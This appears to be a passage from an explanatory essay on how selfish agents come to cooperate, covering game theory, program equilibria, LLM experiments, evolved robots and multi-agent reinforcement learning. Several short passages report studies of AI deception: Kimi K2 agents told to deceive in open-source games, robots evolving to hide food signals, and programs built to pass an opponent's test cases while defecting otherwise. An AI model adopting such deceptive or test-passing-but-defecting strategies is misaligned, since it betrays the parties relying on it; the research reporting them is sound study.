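Suppose that two selfish players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, they play another with probability *w*. Each player uses a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then always defect. Unlike tit for tat, grim trigger doesn't resume cooperation after a defection, even if the other player does.

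A player that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *w*). One that defects gets 3 at once but only 1 in each later round, or 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in all. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 1/2

If the chance of another round is 0.8, a player can expect 10 points by cooperating and 7 by defecting. Defecting later doesn't help either, because the comparison is the same in every round.

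The threat to defect forever is also believable. Once both players expect defection, a player that cooperated would get 0 in that round instead of 1, so it does best to keep defecting. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Both players using grim trigger is an equilibrium when *w* is at least one half, and it remains one after a betrayal.

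The folk theorem extends this result to many other outcomes and games. If another round is likely enough, selfish players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Steady cooperation gives each player 2, so they can sustain it. They can also sustain a pattern in which B always cooperates and A defects in every fourth round. A then averages 2.25 and B only 1.5, but B accepts this because the alternative is 1.

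Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however likely another round is, because a player that cooperates with one that always defects only loses by it. The folk theorem therefore shows that selfish agents can cooperate, but not that they will. They also need some way of coming to expect others to cooperate, as the first tit-for-tat players did if they lived in clusters.

### Contracts and mediators

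Repetition rewards cooperation in later rounds, but a contract can reward it immediately, even if the players never meet again. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore one point better whatever B does, and any payment above 1 point would also make it better.

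A player might hesitate to sign first, since it could be bound while the other is not. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how legal contracts avoid this by making each party's commitment conditional on the other's. Someone still has to enforce the payment, since a promise alone would not bind a selfish player.

Players can also hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If B acts independently, A gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than defecting, and it is better whenever B delegates.

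Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, a sufficiently detailed reputation system, mediators and contracts can all support cooperation in equilibrium, provided that cooperation leaves every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. But the worse equilibrium remains possible in each case. For example, if two players each expect the other to reject every contract, signing has no effect, so both may refuse to sign and then defect.

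### Agents that can read each other's programs

People cannot inspect one another's minds, but programs can read other programs. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a game in which each player submits a program that sees the other player's program before it chooses. Both players can submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

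The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once and can't punish each other later. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

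Tennenholtz also proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for games played only once. With suitable programs, players can reach any combination of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In a larger group, every program compares itself with all the others. If one differs, the rest choose the actions that hold its owner to that minimum.

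This kind of cooperation is fragile because it requires identical programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to cause defection, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Agents from two different companies would almost never have the same code.

The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoid this problem by looking for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperating if they find one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then by this theorem it can prove the statement itself. The programs can prove that "both programs cooperate"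 would be true if it were provable, because both would then find the proof and cooperate. They can therefore prove the statement itself, so they cooperate. No opponent can exploit them, because they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. Different programs of this kind also cooperate with one another.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that resembles tit for tat. With a small probability, say one in twenty, it cooperates. Otherwise it does whatever the opponent's program does against it. When two copies meet, A's program has to compute what B's does, which may depend on what A's does, and so on. Each step has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the chain with cooperation, which every earlier step then copies, so both programs cooperate. Against a constant defector, the program cooperates one time in twenty. The defector therefore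 averages 1.1 points instead of the 2 it could have had by cooperating.

A readable program gives even a selfish agent a disposition that others can recognise, which is what Frank thought visible emotions do for people. But readable programs don't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the programs can learn about each other. If one agent's program defects regardless of what it reads, the other agent can do no better than defect.

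Nobody can read a language model's intentions from its parameters in this way, but the model can write a short program to act for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

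In one experiment, researchers had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and rewrite them after seeing the opponent's code and the results. They told some agents only to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a player who takes one of the other's coins gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Even when told to deceive, agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. This suggests that letting agents read each other's programs limits what they can gain by deception, though a more capable model might hide deception in its code better than Kimi K2 did.

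### Six language models told to maximise their own points

An agent that acts for a client may have to put that client first. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that an agent managing someone's money should not give it away without permission. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether agents with a selfish goal would cooperate once the arrangements made cooperation worthwhile. They used the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public-goods game, the trust game with the $4 investment and a version of the traveller's dilemma.

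In this last game, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, either could earn $6 instead by naming $4. If both name $4, either could earn $5 by naming $3. By the same reasoning, selfish sellers end up naming $2.

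The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

For both repetition and reputation, the prompts stated that there was an 80% chance of another round and showed what had happened in the last three rounds. With repetition, a model kept the same partners. With reputation, its partners changed every round, and it saw either only their records or also the records of the players they had met before. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to use the winning design.

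The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation (partners' own records)** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
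| **Reputation (with earlier partners' records)** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to better-scoring models. The six models started with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps each model's share grew or shrank according to its score. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because those scores did not come from fixed match-ups.

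Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the little cooperation there was. More selfish models displaced GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half the time in three of the games. With any of those arrangements, selection increased cooperation, because models that cooperated reliably with each other did better as the others disappeared. In the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest score in the original mixture of models but the second-lowest by the end. Axelrod saw a similar decline in programs that depended on easily exploited opponents.

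Reputation had much less effect, although in theory an 80% chance of another round should have been enough to support cooperation. The models treated partners with no record better than partners that had just cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the models saw only their partners' own records, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. A selfish agent should value a good reputation more when it expects more rounds. These models were probably not working out what a good reputation was worth, and an agent has to recognise an incentive to cooperate before it can act on it.

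These results are weak evidence of how the models would act without the instruction to maximise points. Even with that instruction, some of their cooperation may have come from habits learned from human writing, though such habits had little effect in the one-off games. Selection was limited to these six models, so a score near 1 does not mean that cooperation would last if a new model built to exploit the others were added.

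The results still count strongly against the premise that an agent without social drives will free-ride. Given the same selfish instruction, the models cooperated far more when cooperation benefited them. The premise could still hold, but only in situations where no available arrangement makes cooperation in the agent's interest.

### Last rounds, hidden acts and strangers

A threat to stop cooperating has no force in a round that both players know is the last, and by backward induction it has no force in earlier rounds either. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by running 15 rounds without telling the models when play would end. Contracts and mediators can still support cooperation in a known last round because they do not depend on later rounds.

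Backward induction also requires each player to be fairly sure that the other is selfish and will follow the same reasoning. Suppose A knows that two rounds remain, and B has cooperated so far. B plays tit for tat with probability *p*, and otherwise will defect in both rounds. A will defect in the last round whatever happens, but must decide whether to cooperate in this one.

| A's choice now | A's total if B plays tit for tat | A's total if B defects |
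|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Defect** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating now is better if *p* is more than one half. A selfish agent may therefore cooperate until the round before the last because it believes its partner returns favours. People do not seem to follow backward induction closely either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts informal experiments from a 1951 report by Howard Raiffa, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts.

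Threats and contracts both deter betrayal less when it can be hidden. If the chance of another round is 0.8, a player who betrays a partner using grim trigger gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round, of which there are four on average. If the partner discovers the betrayal only with probability *d*, the expected loss is 4*d*, so a player gains by betraying when *d* is below 1/4. The contract with a 2-point penalty stops deterring betrayal at a higher chance of discovery, when *d* is below 1/2. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of discovery if the agent can bear it, but no penalty deters an act that nobody can discover.

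Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that have only partial information about each other's programs. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if A knows only how B's program behaves in a few test cases, B can submit a program that passes those tests and defects in every other case. Partial information about a program helps only if it reveals what the program will do.

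Strangers who will not meet again have no future dealings to protect, so they need contracts, mediators, readable programs or reputations to cooperate. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) studied self-interested agents that could save effort by delivering packages for one another. Over many dealings, agents that returned help did better than selfish ones. But a selfish newcomer could get some help from each of these agents before that agent learned to refuse. Sen accepts that selfishness is the logical choice for agents that meet only once or a few times.

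The helpful agents needed fewer dealings to outperform the selfish ones if they shared their opinions of others. This gave selfish agents a reason to lie, since they could look better by damaging others' reputations. Sen therefore had agents learn whose opinions to trust, which protected them even when selfish agents coordinated their lies. Reputation protects strangers only if enough of what they hear about each other is true.

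### When one agent is much stronger

Cooperation can also fail among agents that meet indefinitely and see everything, if one of them has little to fear from the other. Suppose that a strong agent gets 2 per round by cooperating with a weak one. It can instead betray the weak agent once for 3 and then take 2.5 in every later round, because the weak agent cannot stop it. The strong agent's expected totals are

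cooperating: 2/(1 − *w*)

betraying: 3 + 2.5*w*/(1 − *w*)

| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating | Total from betraying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 25.5 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 250.5 |

A longer future makes betrayal more attractive to the strong agent here, whereas between equals it makes cooperation more attractive. By betraying, the strong agent gets 1 point more than the cooperative payoff of 2 in the first round and half a point more in every later round, so it never prefers to cooperate, however patient it is. The folk theorem does not apply to the cooperative outcome, because the weak agent cannot hold the strong one below 2.5. Readable programs and mediators do not help either, since the strong agent can refuse to take part and still get 2.5.

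The weak agent might be able to buy cooperation. Suppose each agent gets 2 per round when both cooperate. If the strong agent betrays the weak one, the strong agent gets 3 in that round and 2.5 in each later round, while the weak agent gets 0 and then 0.5. Cooperation produces 4 points per round in total, compared with 3 after a betrayal, so the weak agent can share some of the difference. If it pays the strong agent 0.75 per round, it keeps 1.25 and the strong agent gets 2.75. Betrayal then gains the strong agent only 0.25 once and loses it 0.25 in every later round, so it does better to cooperate if the chance of another round is more than one half. This works only as long as the strong agent cannot simply take the payment as well.

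A social drive could make the payment unnecessary. If the strong agent valued the weak agent's points more than half as much as its own, it would prefer to cooperate for 2 points per round, even if no more rounds followed.

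## Do learning agents find cooperation alone, or must it be put into their reward?

A selfish agent that knows the rules of a game can work out when cooperation would benefit it, but a learning agent has to find out by trying actions and repeating those that score well. It may therefore never learn to cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit it in the long run, because its first attempts fail. Designers can reward the agent only for its own points and hope that it discovers cooperation, or they can add a social drive to its reward. Researchers have tried both, with robots that improved over generations and with programs that improved through practice.

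### Robots bred by selection

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, bred simulated robots to see when they would help one another. Eight small wheeled robots shared an arena with eight food items and earned points by pushing the items to a white wall. A robot could keep the *c* points for an item, or give them up so that the other seven shared *b* points equally. The experiment tested whether robots would help one another when their relatedness exceeded *c*/*b*. Each robot had a neural network, a simple program that turned sensor readings into movements. The network's 33 connection strengths were the robot's genes, and all started at random values.

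Robots with more points passed on more of their genes. The experimenters controlled relatedness by filling the groups with clones. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, relatedness is 0.75, because two robots picked at random are clones of each other three times in four. The experimenters tested every combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit, letting 20 populations of 1,600 robots evolve for 500 generations under each.

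Sharing became common whenever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half their food on average, but the amount varied widely between populations, as expected if selection favors neither sharing nor selfishness and only chance is at work. The robots could not remember past interactions or tell clones from outsiders, and they got no bonus for sharing, so the experimenters produced altruism just by controlling which robots were grouped together.

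Returning favours proved much harder to evolve. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) describes simulated pairs of robots that gathered food and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot got free five times faster if its partner came close and stayed there, which took time from the partner's own foraging. Helping became common when partners were clones, but unrelated robots avoided a stuck partner. The researchers then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped. After 2,000 generations in each of ten runs, the robots still hardly ever helped, and their partner's record made no difference.

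These robots were capable of reciprocity. André and Nolfi bred efficient reciprocators in 1,500 generations by rewarding robots for helping a helpful partner and penalising them for helping an unhelpful one. Like the first tit-for-tat players, the reciprocators did badly when they were rare among selfish robots but spread once there were enough of them. When the researchers added about one reciprocator per generation to populations that got no reward for reciprocity, reciprocity lasted in all 15 runs. This is a weaker test than a single introduction because new reciprocators kept being added.

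Reciprocity was hard to evolve from selfishness because the intermediate robots did worse than selfish ones. Even the reciprocator most similar to a selfish robot differed from it in 15 connection strengths. Some robots with only part of these changes were so attracted to their partner that they neglected to eat, and others bumped into it and couldn't get away. A model that treats tit for tat as one mutation away from constant defection leaves this problem out. André and Nolfi studied only one task, but in it a designer's reward got reciprocity started and the robots' own interests then helped sustain it.

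Robots can also evolve to withhold information. In Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, robots competed for food and could emit blue light visible to the others' cameras. At first they emitted it at random. Once they became good at finding food, the light from robots gathered around it gave away its location, and selection quickly favoured robots that concealed this information. Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, roughly 60% of the robots never lit up near food, while about 10% usually did. A third were strongly attracted to blue light and another third were repelled by it.

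The robots never hid their light completely, because the less it revealed, the less a robot gained by hiding it. But they came to withhold useful information without being told to, because they were competing. Despite the magazine's headline, they were not deceptive in the way that drongos are, since staying dark near food is not a false signal.

### Why independent learners defect

A reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring and corrects it after every attempt. In Q-learning, a common method, the correction is

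new estimate = old estimate + *s* × (reward + *γ* × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

where *s* sets the speed of learning. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards.

Two learners are independent if each treats the other as part of its surroundings. When two independent learners, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma, each gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so both learn to defect. As B cooperates less, A's reward falls from 3 towards 1, but A treats this as its surroundings getting worse and does not connect it with its own defection.

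Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied independent learners in sequential social dilemmas. In these games, an agent cooperates or defects through its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions over many steps, rather than through any single move. A cooperative policy and a defecting policy form a dilemma if the total rewards they produce have the same structure as those in the prisoner's dilemma or a related game.

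In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, the learners fired often when apples grew back slowly or removed players stayed away for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a single prey, and both get a reward if they are both nearby when one catches it. The larger this shared reward, the more they hunted together. Independent learners can therefore cooperate when cooperation quickly earns each of them more.

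### Learning with an eye to the partner's learning

An agent that knows that its partner is learning too can try to influence what it learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method called LOLA that does this. Let *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ stand for the parameters that determine each agent's policy, and let *V*ᴬ be the total reward A can expect. An independent learner adjusts *θ*ᴬ to increase *V*ᴬ(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ), taking B's policy as it is. A LOLA agent adjusts *θ*ᴬ to increase

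*V*ᴬ(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ + Δ*θ*ᴮ)

where Δ*θ*ᴮ is the change that B is about to make to its own parameters. B is assumed to take a small step in whatever direction most increases B's reward. That direction depends on how A behaves, so A can choose its behaviour partly for the effect it will have on B.

The exchange of gifts shows how this can lead to reciprocity. Suppose that A helps with probability *x* after B has helped and with probability *z* after B has refused, and that the chance of another round is 0.9. By helping, B loses 1 point now and gains an average of 0.9 × 2 × (*x* − *z*) points in the next round, so B learns to help if *x* − *z* is more than about 0.56. B therefore learns to refuse if A always helps (*x* = *z* = 1), but learns to help if A plays tit for tat (*x* = 1, *z* = 0). A LOLA agent in A's position takes into account how its behavior affects what B learns, while an independent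 learner ignores it.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents learn to play something close to tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though each is trained to maximize only its own reward. Reciprocity can therefore arise without a social drive. But the agents did not find it through ordinary learning alone, because their designers had built in the assumption that the partner learns and a way to predict how it learns.

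A LOLA agent treats its partner as an independent learner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. This may be why LOLA agents can move away from outcomes that should be stable. *LOQA* (2024) lists several fixes, including one that makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent and another that combines LOLA with a more stable method. LOLA also needs either the partner's parameters or a model of the partner built from its behaviour, and its calculations are demanding for large neural networks.

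### How much the future has to count

Simpler learners can also sustain cooperation if they remember the last round and value the future enough. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the conditions under which cooperation is stable, meaning that learners return to it after drifting slightly away. The discount factor *γ*, the weight learners give to future rewards, has the same role here as the chance of another round has for tit for tat. Grim trigger is stable only if *γ* > *c*/*b*, and Pavlov only if *γ* > *c*/(*b* − *c*).

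| Benefit of help, if the cost is 1 | Grim trigger needs *γ* above | Pavlov needs *γ* above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 (impossible) |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/4 |

Pavlov requires more patience but is more robust to the random actions that learners take while exploring. In simulations, agents that began by defecting reliably learned Pavlov when the benefits were large enough. Grim trigger could become unstable when agents valued the future highly and explored little.

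Tit for tat is not stable for these learners at any value of *γ*. If A plays tit for tat and B is patient, B earns most by always cooperating, even after A defects, so B stops retaliating. If B is impatient, it learns to always defect. LOLA agents can still learn tit for tat because they account for how retaliation changes their partner, whereas Geng and colleagues' agents look for the best reply to their partner's current policy.

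Patience can also support cooperation between strangers. If agents learn their partners' reputations with probability *q*, and reputations depend only on whether an agent helped, cooperation with partners in good standing requires *γq* > *c*/*b*. Agents that discount the future more must therefore know a larger share of reputations. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and a *γ* of 0.9, they must know more than about 56%.

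In groups, patience reaches a limit. Geng and colleagues analysed a public-goods game in which the pot grows by a factor *r*₁ while a shared environment is in good condition and by a smaller factor *r*₂ once it has deteriorated. Each defector makes deterioration more likely, and the environment recovers only if everyone contributes. Contributing in both conditions is stable if

group size < *r*₁ + *γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

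provided that *γ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) is at least 1. If *r*₁ is 3, *r*₂ is 1 and *γ* is 0.9, the limit is 4.8, so groups of four can sustain cooperation but groups of five cannot. Even a *γ* just below 1 would not help the larger group.

Selfish learners can also appear to settle on cooperation during training only because they have explored too little. In a one-off exchange of gifts, defection always brings a higher reward, yet this can happen to Q-learners that start with high estimates for cooperation. When a gift is worth 2 to the receiver and takes 1 from the giver, it can happen if they choose at random less than about 29% of the time. Their estimates are wrong, and more exploration would correct them. A designer who sees selfish learners cooperate therefore needs to check that they have tried defecting often enough to estimate its reward accurately.

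These results show that self-interested learners can learn to cooperate in small games with a few situations to remember. Cooperation is harder to learn in games where they have to discover which actions are cooperative. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, most learning algorithms fail to produce any cooperation in Clean Up, where agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Cleaning takes many steps and brings no immediate reward, and the apples it produces go to whoever is in the orchard.

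### Putting the partner's payoff into the reward

An intrinsic reward can make cooperation worthwhile at once. The simplest expresses concern for others by adding the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight *λ*, to the agent's own:

A's reward = A's payoff + *λ* × B's payoff

If B cooperates, A gets 2 + 2*λ* by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 3*λ* by cooperating and 1 + *λ* by defecting. In both cases cooperating is better if *λ* > 1/2. For any exchange of gifts the condition is *λ* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the giver loses and *b* is what the recipient gains, so *λ*, the weight a designer chooses, has the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

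Inequity aversion instead penalises differences between payoffs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it as a model of human behaviour, and Edward Hughes and colleagues gave it to learning agents in 2018. For two players it is

A's reward = A's payoff − *α* × (amount by which A is behind) − *β* × (amount by which A is ahead)

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 3*β* by defecting, so cooperating is better if *β* > 1/3. If B defects, A gets −3*α* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting is better however large *β* is. The table compares three agents, using a weight of 0.6 for concern and penalties of *β* = 0.5 and *α* = 0 for inequity aversion.

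| A's drive | A's choice | A's reward if B cooperates | A's reward if B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| | Defect | 3 | 1 |
| **Concern for B** | Cooperate | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| | Defect | 3 | 1.6 |
| **Aversion to being ahead** | Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| | Defect | 1.5 | 1 |

An agent with enough concern for its partner always cooperates, so a selfish partner can exploit it in every round, as with Kuipers's bonus. The agent has no reason to stop, because it gets a reward of 1.8 when exploited and would get only 1.6 by defecting. An agent averse to being ahead isn't tempted to exploit a cooperator and protects itself against a defector, but two such agents can get stuck in mutual defection if they don't trust each other. With the numbers in the table, A does better by cooperating only if it thinks the probability that B will cooperate is above 2/3. If A also dislikes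 being behind, with *α* = 0.5, that probability must exceed 5/6.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two drives in one formula:

A's reward = (*a* × (A's payoff)^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × (B's payoff)^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *a* is the weight on A's own payoff, and a lower *ρ* means a stronger preference for equal payoffs. With *a* = 1/2 and *ρ* = 1, the reward is the average of the two payoffs. Cooperating with a defector then gives A a reward of 1.5, while defecting against one gives 1, so A always cooperates. If *ρ* falls to 1/2, cooperating with a defector gives only 0.75, so A defects against defectors but still prefers to cooperate with cooperators. A modestly stronger preference for equal payoffs can thus turn an exploitable agent into one that needs to trust its partner. In Clean Up and in Harvest,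 where apples stop growing back if agents eat too many, agents with the combined drive earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally.

Group size affects how strong a drive has to be. The table gives the minimum weights for the public-goods game with a multiplier of 1.5.

| What the designer adds to the reward | Minimum weight, group of 3 | Minimum weight, group of 30 |
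|---|---|---|
| **Others' average payoff** | 1 | 19 |
| **Others' total payoff** | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| **Penalty for the average amount by which the agent is ahead** | 0.5 | 0.95 |

A concern for others' average payoff that works in a small group will fail in a large one, because one agent's contribution hardly changes that average. The penalty for earning more than others stays below 1 in a group of any size, but it works only if the agent expects everyone else to contribute.

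In 2019 Tom Eccles and colleagues gave agents a drive to reciprocate, in the form of an intrinsic reward for matching how "nice" their partners were, and this led to cooperation in Clean Up. In a simpler version, an agent might lose *k* points whenever its choice differed from its partner's. With a cooperator it would get 2 by cooperating and 3 − *k* by defecting, so it would do better by cooperating whenever *k* was above 1. It would still defect against a defector. This has the same strengths and weaknesses as a penalty for being ahead, but the agent has to observe its partner's choices rather than its partner's score.

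### Who does the cleaning

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compared social drives in three games. All their agents used the same standard learning algorithm. Because rewards in these games come at different times, an agent judged how well each player was doing by a running total in which old rewards gradually fade:

new total = *δ* × old total + latest reward

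Its social drive then applied to these totals. The researchers trained each version eight times, after choosing its settings in separate runs.

Agents without a social drive rarely cleaned the river in Clean Up. Groups of five agents whose reward depended on the others' average reward did clean it, and they collected the most apples, about 1,530 per episode. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing during the whole run. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. This inequality arose even though all five had the same social drive. An agent with this drive is rewarded when others eat the apples its cleaning produces, even if it never eats any itself, so an altruistic drive can sustain an unfair division of labour as easily as a fair one.

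Inequity-averse agents that could see everyone's actual rewards had a different problem. An agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, although the cleaner would soon have apples to eat. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating altogether.

Mohamed and colleagues worked around this with agents that estimated both what each player had already earned and what it was likely to earn in the future. The agents did not know one another's rewards, so each learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did. It then applied that prediction to what the others saw and did, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group collected about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group, but each agent got about 270.

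Inequity aversion did much worse in Harvest. In this version, a player could fire a beam that took 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. If an agent that is 60 points behind another fires at it, the agent loses 1 point but shrinks the gap to 11, so it gains by firing if *α* is more than 1/49. Even a very slight dislike of being behind can therefore be a reason to attack. With access to actual rewards, inequity-averse groups of seven either fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting, and their total averaged −1,935. Agents with a general concern for others did better. One version, which used estimated rewards to adjust how the agents learned, doubled the total that selfish agents earned. Its agents ate their apples four times later on average, which left more to grow back.

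In the third game, Escape Room, at least half the agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the others can leave through a door and earn 10 each. The best possible total for five agents is 17, with three at the lever and two at the door. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. Agents with a suitable social drive reached 17, but the same three pulled the lever every time. When given a lasting record of who had earned more, the agents shared the lever-pulling more evenly, but their total fell to about a quarter of the maximum because they had no way to agree whose turn it was.

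*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* found that groups of five people playing Clean Up took turns and kept the river clean when they could identify each other and track each person's contributions, but failed when everyone was anonymous. Artificial agents did the same if they had an intrinsic reward for reputation, which mainly penalised contributing less than their peers and, to a smaller degree, contributing much more. A concern for reputation is therefore enough to reproduce the human pattern, though people may cooperate for other reasons.

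### Can selection supply the drive?

Designers chose all these drives by hand, but in 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues evolved them instead. Their agents learned within each lifetime from a reward that included social terms, and selection between lifetimes set the strength of those terms. Altruistic drives did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own points, but they could evolve when each agent's success was tied to its group's. This agrees with the breeding experiments on robots, where altruism appeared only when the benefits went to relatives. An automated search for good drives will therefore find social ones only if its designer scores agents partly by how others fare.

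A designer can also derive a reward from examples of good outcomes. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, ranked groups by how well they withstood disruptions to a shared supply of apples, taking into account how much was left and how equally agents had eaten. A program then inferred a reward that favoured the better-ranked behaviour. Agents that learned from this reward mixed with their individual one used up the apples less often. The designer still had to specify what counted as a good outcome for the group, though not the drive itself.

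### Reliability, exploitation and knowledge of others

An intrinsic reward starts cooperation more reliably than a longer view of the future, because the agent benefits from its first cooperative act. But the reward has to fit the game. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the weight *β* needs to exceed 1/3 (see the table above). The agents' *β* was only 0.05, so the formula predicts this failure, and the result is little evidence about inequity aversion with a suitable weight.

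A fixed bonus is less reliable than a penalty proportional to an agent's lead when all the payoffs grow in proportion. If every payoff in the game triples, *β* still needs to exceed only 1/3, because the temptation to defect and the inequality grow together. Kuipers's fixed bonus and penalty together favor cooperation by 2 points, which outweighs a temptation of 1 point but not one of 3, so his agents would start defecting.

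Agents that learn reciprocity from self-interest are harder to exploit than agents with an unconditional concern for others, because they cooperate only while they get something in return. But they have no reason to spare a partner too weak to retaliate, whereas concern for others still protects that partner. An aversion to being ahead of others offers some protection both against being exploited and against exploiting weak partners, provided that the agents begin by trusting each other.

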